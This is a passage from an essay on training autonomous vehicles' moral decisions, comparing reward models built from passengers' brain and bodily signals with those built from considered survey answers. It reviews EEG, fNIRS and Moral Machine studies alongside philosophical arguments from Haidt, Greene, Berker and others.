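Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney have since done something similar with EEG. For *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), Zhuoli Zhuang and colleagues recruited 32 people to drive in virtual reality while wearing a 64-electrode cap. They kept the data from 20, excluding the other 12 because they had motion sickness or did not engage enough with the task. Losing more than a third of the participants is a serious drawback for a method meant to represent people's responses, especially if people who get sick in a simulator also prefer gentler driving.

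The participants followed another car closely and were told that a third car was right behind them. The car in front braked suddenly at unpredictable intervals. In some sessions the participants had to brake themselves, while in others software handled the pedals and they only steered. Their brains produced a much larger P3 when they had to brake. The timing of the peak was also related to how quickly they reacted, although this was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

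The car in front braked suddenly in both sessions, so the larger P3 probably reflects the effort of responding as well as surprise. Zhuang and colleagues interpret it as a sign of mental effort. A passenger in a driverless car has no brake pedal, so her brain might react much less to the same danger.

The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict from a short sequence of images whether a braking event would produce a strong response. They counted a response as strong if it exceeded 1.7 microvolts, a threshold they picked partly because it divided the training examples in half. Guessing would therefore be right about 50 per cent of the time, and the network was right 82 per cent. Three standard image-recognition networks were right 79 to 81 per cent of the time, and the small one ran more than twice as fast.

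At each moment, a simulated car learning to drive received the reward

−*y* − 100*c* − ω*s* + δ*g*

where *y* is the predicted probability of a strong brain response, *c* is 1 if the car has just collided and 0 otherwise, *s* is 1 if it is almost stationary, and *g* rewards a good following distance. The weights ω and δ set how much the last two terms count. The brain term can cost the car at most one point at a time, so the car would have to spend 100 steps in the most alarming kind of scene to lose as much as it loses in one collision. The term works as an early warning, much like the pulse in the maze.

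### Brain responses against explicit choices

Zhuang and colleagues also compared their method with the usual way of learning from people. Three participants watched pairs of two-second driving clips and said which they preferred, or that they could not tell. The researchers used these 2,000 answers to train a reward model with the same Bradley–Terry formula that Mbrice and colleagues used, then replaced the brain term in the car's training with this model.

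The researchers trained each kind of car five times from different random starting points, then tested it in a simulated town that was not used in training. The driving score is the percentage of the route the car completes, reduced by 40 per cent for each collision. The table gives the averages and the spread.

| Extra reward | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
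| Trained on 2,000 explicit choices | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Trained on brain responses | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The brain-trained car came first in both tasks, but the spreads overlap heavily. It led the car trained on explicit choices by 13 points in emergency braking and 8 points in left turns. If the figures after the ± sign are standard deviations across the five runs, the standard errors of these leads are about 22 and 13 points, so two equally good methods would often differ by that much by chance. Its lead over a car with no extra reward is much clearer in emergency braking, at 63 points with a standard error of about 16, but not in left turns.

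One of the reported spreads may also be wrong. In emergency braking, the brain-trained car completed 85 ± 43 per cent of the route. Percentages between 0 and 100 that average 85 cannot have a standard deviation as large as 43, so either the figure is wrong or the ± sign does not refer to a standard deviation.

The comparison is hard to treat as a test of emotions against explicit choices, because 20 people supplied the brain data and only three supplied the choices. The claimed saving in effort is also doubtful. The explicit choices took about ten hours to collect, while the 20 participants spent about eight hours in the braking sessions, not counting the time to fit the electrodes or the sessions of the 12 people whose data the researchers discarded.

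The larger gap is that neither task involved a moral disagreement. Everybody wants the car to brake before it hits the vehicle in front, so the researchers could compare every method on the same driving score. No such score exists for the brake-failure case. Their reward function gives a collision a penalty of 100 regardless of who is hurt, so hitting two pedestrians would carry the same penalty as hitting the barrier. Any difference would have to come from the predicted brain response, and the researchers acknowledge that their predictor works only for the scenarios on which they trained it. Even a better predictor would steer the car towards the less surprising or less demanding crash, which is not necessarily the morally better choice.

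### Passengers instead of drivers

Some researchers have begun to measure passengers' responses, since everyone in a self-driving car will be a passenger. In *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?*, Perello-March, Burns and colleagues (2023) used near-infrared imaging to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain in 23 people in an automated driving simulator. Blood oxygen rose with traffic complexity and with the risk people said they felt.

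A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing went further and let the signal influence the car. In *Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) showed simulated rides to ten people aged 18 to 29 with no driving experience. In the rides, the car in front braked, another car cut in or a pedestrian crossed the road. The participants first pressed a button whenever they felt at risk. For each person, the researchers trained a program to recognise these moments from the brain signal. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on risky and safe moments, was 77 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing.

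In the next stage, a car learned to drive while the participant watched. When the program detected risk, the learning system let a simple, cautious car-following model control the speed and learned to copy it. Each participant watched 30 of these training rides in each scenario, alternating with 30 test rides in which the learning system drove alone.

Cars trained this way improved faster and drove more smoothly than cars that learned without help, but the safety results were mixed. When another car cut in, the cars trained with brain signals kept a longer minimum time to collision in the later rides. In the other two scenarios, they did so only in the early rides. After that, the unassisted cars' minimum time to collision was at least as long, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to those cars being overcautious, for example braking sharply for a pedestrian who was still far away.

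The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the passengers' brain signals. The comparison cars had no cautious model that could take over, and a car might have learned just as fast if that model had taken over at random or whenever the gap ahead became short. The program also learned to recognise risk from button presses, so Zhang and colleagues cannot tell whether the brain signal is ever a better guide than the button. The brain signal is slower than the button, and they say the delay makes it hard to catch dangers that develop quickly. Its practical advantage is that a passenger can wear a headband for a whole journey but would soon tire of pressing a button.

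The same group also gave the learning system a risk estimate that combines brain signals with a calculation from the traffic scene. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested this with 20 participants and report in *Brain-in-the-Loop Learning for Intelligent Vehicle Decision-Making* that it kept the car cautious in continuously dangerous scenes. The car's task was again to avoid hitting anyone.

### When the driving style stays the same

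A study with a real car suggests that bodily signals may be too coarse for harder choices. *Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals* (Scharringa, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, analysed data from 32 people aged 18 to 82 who rode around a test track in Germany. A professional driver stood in for the automated system and drove two calm laps and two aggressive ones, past pedestrians, roadworks and another vehicle. After each event, the passengers rated their comfort and safety from 1 to 5.

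Across all the laps, passengers with more peaks in skin conductance gave lower ratings, with correlations of about −0.5. But when Scharringa analyzed the calm and aggressive laps separately, the relationship largely disappeared. Aggressive driving had made people sweat more and give lower ratings, so sweating and ratings were correlated across the whole data set. Some weakening was to be expected within each style because ratings varied less, but sweating became almost useless for predicting ratings.

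A program using only skin conductance correctly identified whether a ride had been calm or aggressive 89 per cent of the time. It predicted the exact ratings of people whose data it had not been trained on only 29 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Always giving the most common rating would have been right 35 to 45 per cent of the time. The program's accuracy rose to between 54 and 58 per cent after Scharringa tuned it to each passenger using some of that passenger's own ratings. As in the Tsinghua study, bodily signals became a useful guide to people's feelings only once people had expressed those feelings in another way.

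In an unavoidable crash, every manoeuvre is violent, so a signal that separates a gentle ride from a rough one doesn't help much in choosing between hitting a barrier and hitting pedestrians.

The thesis also found that passengers felt safer and more comfortable in scenes with a pedestrian than in those with another vehicle, which makes sense because a pedestrian is little threat to somebody inside a car. So in ordinary driving, a car trained to keep its passengers calm might take more care around lorries than around people on foot. In the earlier overtaking example, a car trained on the passenger's skin response could choose the path close to the cyclist because it is safer for the passenger, even if she would choose the other path when asked.

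People's bodies also differ in how strongly they react. The youngest passengers, aged 18 to 34, had the largest peaks, so averaging everyone's raw signals would give them more influence than older passengers. Putting people on a common scale is therefore a problem here, as it is with questionnaires.

### Responses to a car's moral decisions

Unlike the studies described so far, *Let the Driver off the Hook?* (Kuhn, Reit and colleagues, 2024) asked people to react to a choice between victims. Its 33 participants rode in a driving simulator for eight minutes, then saw still pictures of a self-driving car facing a child who had jumped into the road. The car could swerve into a truck and kill the participant, swerve onto the pavement and kill an elderly person, or carry on and kill the child. In a fourth version, it stopped in time. Every participant saw all four outcomes in random order and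 answered questions about their feelings after each.

The questionnaire ratings differed mainly between the three deaths and the safe stop. These were some of the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Who dies | Anger | Fear | Disgust | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| The elderly person | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| The child | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
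| Nobody | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

All four emotions were strongest when the child died, but the differences between the deaths were small. The only statistically significant difference was in disgust, which was stronger for the child's death than for the participant's own.

The bodily measures differed even less between outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues used EEG on 21 of the participants to compare a slow brain rhythm on the right and left sides of the forehead. Some neuroscientists take the balance between the two sides as a sign of whether a person wants to approach something or withdraw from it, which would make it closer to valence than the P3 is. Usable recordings from 18 people showed no significant difference between the outcomes. The scene in which nobody was hurt had the most negative average, which the researchers suggest may be because its picture included an exclamation mark.

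Software analyzed the faces of the other 12 participants for signs of emotion. It never detected disgust or contempt, and it detected fear, anger, sadness and surprise in only one person each. It detected joy in two people, including while they looked at pictures of someone's death.

Kuhn and colleagues tested too few people to rule out real differences in the brain signals, and still pictures with captions may not have moved anyone very much. Even so, a developer with only their EEG and face data could not have trained a car to treat killing a child as worse than stopping in time, a judgment every participant could have given immediately if asked.

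EEG worked better in an experiment at the University of Oldenburg in Germany, because people saw decisions they could disagree with. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann (2025) showed 34 people dilemmas built from the Moral Machine's pictures. Each person chose an outcome, saw what an AI had supposedly decided, and rated that decision from 1 to 7. There was no AI, only a program that agreed with the person exactly half the time.

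When the supposed AI disagreed with them, people rated its decision as much less acceptable and their P3 was larger. A slower wave, between 500 and 900 milliseconds after the decision appeared, was also larger. Psychologists associate this wave with stimuli that matter to a person. Bertheau and colleagues suggest that the larger P3 reflects surprise, and that the larger slow wave reflects the importance of a life-or-death decision that went against the participant's own.

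This is the best evidence so far that brain signals contain some information about people's moral disagreement with a car. But the researchers averaged the signals over about 100 decisions of each kind for each person, whereas training a reward model requires a usable signal for each scene. They also knew which decisions people disagreed with only because those people had just pressed a key to say what they wanted, and that key press already gives an engineer the explicit answer.

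The brake-failure case would have been difficult to include. Bertheau and colleagues left out the pedestrian signals because people in their pilot tests often overlooked the small traffic lights in the pictures. Some users of the original Moral Machine may also have missed the lights and spared people without realizing that they had crossed on red.

A second Oldenburg experiment tested whether the same brain response would appear in ordinary traffic. Bertheau and Herrmann (2025), in *Detecting unacceptable behavior of an autonomous vehicle using electroencephalography*, had 33 people say whether they would turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, then watch a simulated car either turn or wait. This time, when the car did the opposite of what they had chosen, the P3 was no larger, but the N2, which comes earlier, was. A program trained to detect disapproval from the P3 in moral dilemmas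 would presumably have missed their disapproval here.

Bertheau and Herrmann also found that people who objected more strongly to the car's disagreements had a bigger difference in their N2 over the front of the head, with a correlation of 0.47. With 33 people, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.15 to 0.70. They found no clear relationship at the two other places on the head they examined, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. The result is still useful because it links a brain signal to how acceptable people found the car's behaviour, not only to whether something unexpected had happened.

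### What a test on moral choices would need

None of these experiments shows whether a car would make better moral choices if it learned from people's emotional responses instead of their answers. A fair test would start with the same people and the same dilemmas for both. Each participant would watch a set of crashes, including both endings of the brake-failure case, while sensors recorded their responses. Participants would also say which ending was better, half of them before the recording session and half after it, because answering first could change what surprises them.

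The choice of dilemmas matters as much as the equipment. Some should include an outcome that participants think is right but find horrible to watch, because they can then approve of the outcome without being calm. The researchers would also need to match each dilemma's two endings for noise, speed and visible injury. Otherwise, a model trained on bodily signals could learn to select a crash just because it is quieter.

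They would then train two reward models of the same design on the same number of comparisons. They would train the first to give a higher score to the ending the participant chose in each pair, and the second to give a higher score to the ending that produced the weaker response, or whichever pattern of response they had decided beforehand to count as approval. A third model, trained on bodily signals shuffled between scenes, would show how much of any success came from the signals themselves.

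A small experiment would not settle the matter. If one model agreed with 82 per cent of the test judgments and the other with 78 per cent, the researchers would need about 800 independent judgments for each model before the gap was twice its standard error. Testing both models on the same judgments would reduce that number, while collecting many judgments from each person would increase it.

The hardest part is agreeing on which judgments the models should be tested against. A model trained on people's choices has an advantage if the test is to predict which ending they will choose in new dilemmas, while a model trained on bodily reactions has one if the test is to predict those reactions. The researchers could instead use the verdicts people reach after hearing arguments on both sides and thinking them over overnight, but somebody who considers first reactions to be moral evidence might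 object to that test too. The researchers would have to choose the test before seeing the results, or each side could pick the one its own model had passed.

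## Should training data record emotional responses or considered answers?

A developer who wants a car to learn people's moral views has to decide whether to record the reactions people have when they see a crash or the judgments they would still defend the next day. A considered answer is one that a person gives after thinking about a case and hearing objections to their first opinion. Most questionnaire data, including the quick clicks on the Moral Machine website, do not meet that standard.

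### The argument for recording feelings

Psychologists, philosophers and engineers have defended different parts of the case for emotional-response data. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A descriptive ethical system should learn what people morally value.
2. People's moral judgments rest largely on their emotions.
3. People's answers also depend on how a question is worded and on how they want to appear.
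4. People find it harder to adjust their bodily responses for an audience.
5. Bodily responses are therefore closer to what people value, so a car should learn from them instead of from answers.

The second premise has well-known defenders. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that a moral judgment usually comes from a quick intuition, and that people look for reasons afterwards. He and his colleagues told people a story about an adult brother and sister who had sex, used contraception and came to no harm. Many insisted that the siblings had done wrong even after running out of reasons. The philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further and holds that to believe that something is wrong is to be disposed to feel disapproval of it, such as anger at others who do it and guilt at doing it oneself.

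There is also good evidence for the third premise. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) point out in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* that support for treating children and elderly people equally was 77 per cent in Bigman and Gray's first study but 61 per cent after the rewording.

Aliman and Kester (2019) make a similar argument about AI in general in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*. They start from a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control systems, that a good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They infer that an AI system must contain a model of people's moral intuitions to avoid violating them. Since they think feeling is part of every moral judgment, they conclude that a model without it will go wrong. In their earlier paper, *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), they recommend virtual reality as a less biased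 way to find out how people would feel about future events. But they don't accept the fifth step, because they would still have people choose what the system should care about.

That step is the weak one, because a response can be hard to fake without revealing anything about values. People can't stop their pupils from shrinking in bright light, for instance. The second premise also supports recording answers as much as it supports using sensors. If Haidt and Prinz are right, a person who says "swerve" is already reporting a judgment based on emotion, and she has said which manoeuvre it favours.

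The argument also assumes that people value whatever moves them most. Suppose some Moral Machine users set their sliders to treat executives and homeless people equally, but sensors showed that an executive's death upset them more. Some might be hiding a real preference for executives. Others might have a bias they sincerely reject, and for them the slider is the better guide to their values.

If brain signals contain moral information that people's answers leave out, adding them to the training data should improve a program's moral judgments. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four small language models. The researchers trained some copies only on written scenarios that people had labelled as acceptable or wrong. They trained others on both the scenarios and brain scans of people reading moral stories and rating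 each action from 1 to 4. These were the average scores on new scenarios, where guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model | Labels only | Labels and brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

Two models did slightly better with the scans and two did worse, but scores varied so much between training runs that chance could explain the differences. The models were also no better at predicting activity in brain areas linked to moral judgment than in visual areas, which Karpov and colleagues included as a control. These results don't support the argument, but they are a weak test of it, because the scans recorded much besides emotion and the scoring used people's written labels.

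### The argument for considered answers

Lazar and Klein (2018) argue in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars* that ethical AI should rest on "our best judgements, not necessarily our first ones". They see moral preferences as more than tastes, because working out what is right takes serious thought. The philosopher John Harris dismisses the Moral Machine's data as "ill informed, unconsidered preferences". Paulo and colleagues think this is a reason to collect the public's views more carefully, not to ignore them.

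Considered answers have the advantage that people can give reasons for them, which a developer needs to extend the answers to new cases. The four characters that Moral Machine users spared most often were a baby, a boy, a girl and a pregnant woman. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, point out that people might favour children because children seem vulnerable. They might also believe that everyone is entitled to a certain number of years, a view called "fair innings". Both reasons favour sparing a child, but if a car must hit either a frail 80-year-old or a healthy 40-year-old, vulnerability favours sparing the older person and fair innings the younger one. A program trained only on choices about children, or only on people's distress when children die, has no basis for preferring either reason.

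Haidt would object that people may invent reasons after they have made a judgment. A developer can test for this by asking the same people about the 80-year-old again a week later. If someone who said she cared about vulnerability now sacrifices the older person, she probably didn't give her real reason, or gave only part of it.

People can also attach conditions to an answer. A respondent might want the car to stay on course in the brake-failure case because the pedestrians crossed on red, but add that it should swerve if the signal was broken. Learning that the signal was broken might change her feelings too, but a recording of her first reaction would not include that condition.

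Considered answers are also easier to check for impartiality than emotional responses. Earlier surveys found that people's preferences depend on whether they imagine themselves as passengers or pedestrians. A researcher can ask respondents to imagine both positions, point out any conflict between their answers, and ask what rule they would accept for strangers. Respondents may still favour themselves, but they will have had to justify that preference.

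Finally, a planner needs a measure of how much worse one outcome is than another. In Lazar and Klein's example, a car must take either a 10 per cent risk of killing a child or a 50 per cent risk of killing a pensioner. It should accept the higher risk to the pensioner only if the child's death counts as more than five times as bad. A choice between two certain deaths doesn't reveal this ratio. The strength of a bodily response doesn't either, because a person who reacts five times as strongly to one death may not think it is five times as bad. Researchers could instead vary the risks and see when the respondent's choice changes.

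Considered answers can still be wrong. In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is wronging Jim's owner. Huck decides to turn Jim in but can't bring himself to do it. His sympathy is a better guide than his principles, which he has taken from a slave-owning society. Expertise doesn't guarantee sound answers either. Paulo and colleagues cite Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that philosophical training makes people less influenced by the order and framing of moral questions.

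### Do moral emotions respond to the wrong things?

The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer think some emotional intuitions have a deeper problem. In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" harms, such as the push in the footbridge case. Areas associated with working memory were more active when people considered "impersonal" harms, such as turning the trolley onto another track.

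Greene proposed a dual-process theory, in which emotion drives typical duty-based judgments, slower reasoning drives typical utilitarian ones, and the two processes compete. In *From neural 'is' to moral 'ought'* (2003), he accepts that facts about the brain do not by themselves show what is right, but argues that they can give people reason to re-evaluate their moral views.

Greene and Singer's main argument has three steps:

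1. The emotions behind duty-based intuitions respond to whether a harm is personal.
2. Whether a harm is personal makes no moral difference.
3. People should therefore distrust those intuitions, but not utilitarian ones.

Singer explains the first step by evolution. For most of human history, people could attack one another only at close range, so they developed a strong aversion to that kind of violence. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or only recently.

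Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, first questions the evidence. One brain area associated with emotion was also active when people made utilitarian judgments about personal harms. The timing data were also misleading. People took an average of 6.8 seconds to approve of a personal harm and 5.0 seconds to reject one, which suggested that those who approved had to overcome an emotion. But the dilemmas included cases such as pushing a hated boss off a building, which nearly everyone rejected quickly. When Greene and his colleagues later excluded such cases, they found no reliable difference.

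Berker's main objection would stand even if the data were perfect. The second step of the argument is a moral judgment, which brain scans cannot establish. Once someone accepts that judgment, it no longer matters whether the intuition came from an emotional part of the brain. A defender of duties could also make the same kind of argument against utilitarian intuitions, claiming that they ignore something important, such as the fact that people are separate individuals. Greene and Singer would then be back in the old dispute between the two theories, without help from neuroscience.

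Berker's objection seems right, but it also counts against the case for emotional data, since coming from emotion would then make a judgment neither worse nor better. A developer has to find out which features of a crash people are responding to and then ask whether those features should matter. Suppose volunteers watch the brake-failure case from the driver's seat. They see the pedestrians' faces when the car stays on course, but only a concrete barrier when it swerves. If their distress changes when they watch the same crashes from above, some of it was a response to the camera angle. Whatever the brain scans showed, the developer would discount that part because the camera angle has no moral importance.

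### Emotion as something people learn

In Greene and Singer's argument, the emotions behind these intuitions are fairly crude alarms. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, instead describes the emotional system as a flexible learning system. On this view, a feeling can sum up a great deal of experience. An experienced driver may feel uneasy beside a row of parked vans near a school before she has thought about the child who might run out. She might not mention the vans in a questionnaire, so a car could learn something from a record of her unease that it would not learn from her answers.

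Railton's defence applies best to everyday driving, which people practise a lot. Veljko Dubljević, whose driving-judgment test AlphaGalileo described, notes that accidents often stem from low-stakes decisions such as whether to roll through a stop sign. Drivers have made such decisions thousands of times and sometimes had a fright. Hardly anyone has had to choose between hitting a barrier and hitting two pedestrians, so people's feelings about that choice must come from other experience.

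Learning can also go wrong when feedback is plentiful. If the drivers filmed in Austin had learned to feel less concern for pedestrians with darker skin, they might have learned efficiently but still learned something unjust. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues more generally, against Railton, that a sophisticated learning system does not justify relying on an intuition unless there are also reasons to trust the intuition.

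In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene compares moral emotions to a camera's automatic settings, which are quick and usually good enough, and reasoning to its manual mode, which is slower but more flexible. He recommends manual mode for unfamiliar problems. In a reply to Railton, he also argues that even well-trained intuitions will often fail where people disagree, and that people most need moral philosophy in these cases. Setting a policy for a whole fleet is both unfamiliar and controversial, so it seems better suited to manual mode. This version of Greene's view does not depend on utilitarians being right about the footbridge case.

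### Feelings about the brake-failure case

People would probably be upset by either outcome in the brake-failure case, so their distress would not show which choice was wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible, and other people would think less of him if he didn't, but he has done nothing wrong.

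The worse choice may not cause people more distress. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues have found, mainly in research on charitable giving, that people's compassion often barely grows as the number of people in need rises, and sometimes shrinks. People may also feel more for a child, or for someone who resembles them.

Suppose a viewer's distress is 10 when one adult dies and rises by 1 for each further adult, while a child's death causes distress of 13. A car that minimises distress would then hit two adult pedestrians, for a distress of 11, rather than swerve and kill a child passenger. It would also hit three. Four would produce a tie, and the car would swerve only for five or more. These figures are invented, but any similar pattern would make the car sacrifice several adults to save one child, even if the viewer had never accepted that trade and would reject it if asked.

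Her answers might also favour the child, as many people's do, but a researcher could ask her whether one child should outweigh three adults, and she could say no. Someone who believes that first reactions are the best moral evidence might reply that her "no" is the distorted answer. If the developer agreed, the car would follow a policy that she rejects on reflection, and it is hard to see how the developer could call that policy her moral view.

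### Using both

Aliman and Kester propose a two-stage method. Each person first decides how much weight to give to measurable factors such as harm and legality. Her weights add up to 1, so nobody gains influence by caring intensely. Before the system goes into use, people then experience simulations of its decisions while researchers measure how pleasant or unpleasant they feel. The total for a simulated event is roughly

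V = Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) d*t*

where Iₙ(*t*) is how person *n* feels at time *t*, with negative numbers for unpleasant feelings. The formula adds up each person's feelings over the whole simulation and then adds everyone's totals together.

This check could mislead a developer about crashes. If one simulation feels like −2 for ten seconds and another feels like −8 for two seconds, the totals are −20 and −16, so the second counts as better even though it felt four times as bad. Simulations of equal length would solve that problem, but the check would still penalise a manoeuvre that people think is right but find horrible. The method seems more useful for ordinary driving, where persistent unease could show that the chosen weights let the car pass too close to cyclists.

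When Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues applied this framework to cars, they used a paper questionnaire instead of sensors. The 100 participants, recruited on campus and aged 18 to 34, rated how relevant 11 factors were to a range of traffic scenes. They also explained their ratings and could suggest missing factors, which led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency. Participants rated the relevance of physical harm, psychological harm, the legality of the car's action and damage to the car differently in life-or-death scenes than in ordinary ones. Weights collected from crash dilemmas may therefore not suit everyday traffic.

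Researchers can also bring in emotion by making the scenes more vivid while still asking for an answer. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared 3D animations with schematic drawings. People who saw animations gave more weight to physical damage and vulnerability, and less to preserving the car. The researchers suggest that stronger emotional engagement may be the reason, but the animations also had movement, colour and depth, which could have made the danger easier to judge. They warn that too much arousal can bias judgment, and they avoided virtual reality so that participants would judge as impartial observers rather than as people in the scene.

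A developer could also use emotional responses to decide which questions to ask again. Berker accepts this kind of role for neuroscience, which he thinks can suggest where to look for morally important features but cannot justify a conclusion. Suppose again that 15 of a person's 100 answers are slips, and that a sensor can distinguish slips from other answers with the 77 per cent accuracy the Tsinghua group achieved for perceived risk. The sensor would flag about 12 slips and 20 other answers. Asking again about those 32 cases would catch most of the slips, whereas asking about 32 cases chosen at random would catch about five.

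That calculation assumes the sensor can detect moral slips more accurately than anyone has shown. Cheaper methods, such as asking people how sure they are or timing their answers, might work as well. Whichever method flags an answer, the flag should not be treated as proof of a mistake. A strong reaction may mean that someone pressed the wrong key, that her principle has a consequence she hadn't noticed, or that the picture was gruesome, and she would have to say which.

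Researchers could instead ask everyone to review their first reactions. The Moral Machine's sliders were a rough attempt at this, but Paulo and colleagues suggest that users may not have wanted to contradict their earlier choices. A better review would ask the question again on another day, with no answer filled in, after participants had read the best case for each manoeuvre. A control group would answer again without reading anything, because some people change their minds anyway. If the arguments changed few people's answers, the company could save money by using first answers, but if they changed many, it would have reason to doubt the millions of quick answers already collected.

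## Is a system that copies people's moral views fit to decide?

Even if a company collected considered answers from everybody, it would still need a reason to base the car's decisions on them. Defenders of descriptive ethical systems appeal to moral disagreement, public acceptance, fairness towards the people at risk, and a theory about what moral facts are.

### Nobody agrees on a moral theory

Philosophers have argued about Foot's tram for almost 60 years, and a car company cannot wait for them to agree. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed their voting system partly for this reason. Their argument is that the car needs some policy and no moral theory has enough support to provide one, but people's judgments about particular cases are available, so the car should follow those judgments.

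Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that people's moral views alone cannot establish what a car ought to do. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Singer's principle that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a normative conclusion. Even if 60 per cent of people would swerve, it does not follow that a car ought to swerve. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) gives another example, that few people are honest, but it does not follow that dishonesty is ethical.

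A developer could close the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever they are. Kim and colleagues accept that this would make the argument valid, but the new premise is hard to defend. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it the same day.

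Filtering the answers doesn't solve the problem, because a developer needs a standard for deciding which ones to remove, and taking that standard from the same answers would be circular. Before collecting any answers, the Moral Machine's designers made a moral choice by leaving race out of their scenarios. Kim and colleagues complain that the resulting data are neither an accurate record of a culture, since they omit a widespread prejudice, nor a moral assessment of the preferences that remain.

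Noothigattu and colleagues' system picks the outcome with the highest average utility, where "utility" measures only what people prefer, including any preferences that come from prejudice. Utilitarians use the word for something valuable in itself, such as happiness, so the system can sound utilitarian, and readers can mistake what people prefer for what is valuable.

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, raises a similar objection to the way researchers test these systems. Engineers usually test a program on a benchmark, a set of examples with a measure of performance. If a program scores 85 per cent on labelled photographs, it has recognised 85 per cent of the objects, because there is a fact about what each photograph shows. The same score on the Moral Machine would show only that a car agrees with most people 85 per cent of the time, so calling the car 85 per cent ethical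 would mean using survey data as a proxy for moral facts.

LaCroix calls this a category mistake, because philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear answer. They change a case until people's intuitions change, as Foot did with her tram driver and her judge, and then try to explain the difference. He is right that agreement with a survey cannot show that a car is ethical, but a survey could still help identify a bad one. One of the models that Agrawal and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine data would have killed a pregnant woman to spare a cat, and comparing its choice with people's answers to that case would have revealed the error.

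A manoeuvre is not right just because most people favour it, since an "ought" does not follow from an "is" alone. Defenders of descriptive systems can use a more modest premise, that when reasonable people disagree about a policy that puts them all at risk, a fair procedure for combining their views should settle it. Voters accept something like this about taxes without believing that a majority is always right. The premise is normative, so the argument no longer breaks Singer's rule, but it now depends on whether a questionnaire is a fair procedure. Kim and colleagues' alternative, which starts from principles, also faces the original disagreement, because many philosophers dispute those principles, and Kim and colleagues say openly that they do not try to defend them in the paper.

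### People may reject cars that do not share their values

Self-driving cars could prevent many deaths, but only if people use them. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) warn that public hostility could drastically slow adoption if nobody resolves the ethics first. They looked at the five countries that the consultancy KPMG had ranked as most ready for the technology. They suggest that people in the Netherlands and Singapore would probably welcome a rule favouring pedestrians who cross legally, but that the rule might anger people in the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom, where the preference for those pedestrians was weaker. However, users in every country they compared favoured the pedestrians who crossed legally, so a weaker preference seems poor evidence that the rule would anger people.

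Respondents in Bonnefon and colleagues' study were reluctant to buy the kind of car they thought most moral, so they would be reluctant to buy one that copied their moral views.

Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, argue that the Moral Machine's questions discourage people from buying self-driving cars. The project makes rare dilemmas vivid, and they think it shows people only those in which saving more lives seems obviously right. People then conclude that they must choose between a moral car and one that protects their family. If they delay buying either, more people will die.

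Furey and Hill use other cases to argue that what people think moral does not really conflict with what they will buy. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five strangers unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill your own four children. Most people think you may choose not to divert it. Another case resembles Goodall's example of the motorcyclist with the helmet. It seems wrong for a car to hit a passenger on the grounds that her seat belt makes her more likely to survive. They conclude that ordinary morality already allows for loyalty to family and for discouraging recklessness.

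That conclusion is too hasty, because even if a parent may refuse to kill her own children, it doesn't follow that she has a right to a car that kills someone else's. Some criticisms of the website are also mistaken. Its scenarios did vary whether pedestrians were obeying the signal, and although Furey and Hill say the project does not control for the order of the cases, Awad and colleagues report that they balanced the order across sessions. A better criticism is that the pictures are ambiguous. When one of the two critics asked relatives to try the site, some took a figure with a medical symbol for a doctor and others took it for a patient, and they judged the case differently as a result.

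Awad and colleagues tested whether the dilemmas frighten people away from self-driving cars. They checked whether people who already knew about such dilemmas had worse attitudes to the cars, and whether showing people the dilemmas for the first time made their attitudes worse. They found no statistical evidence of either. Furey and Hill offer no comparable data, so the evidence is against them, though seeing the dilemmas once in a survey is much milder than seeing years of headlines about them.

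### The people at risk should have a say

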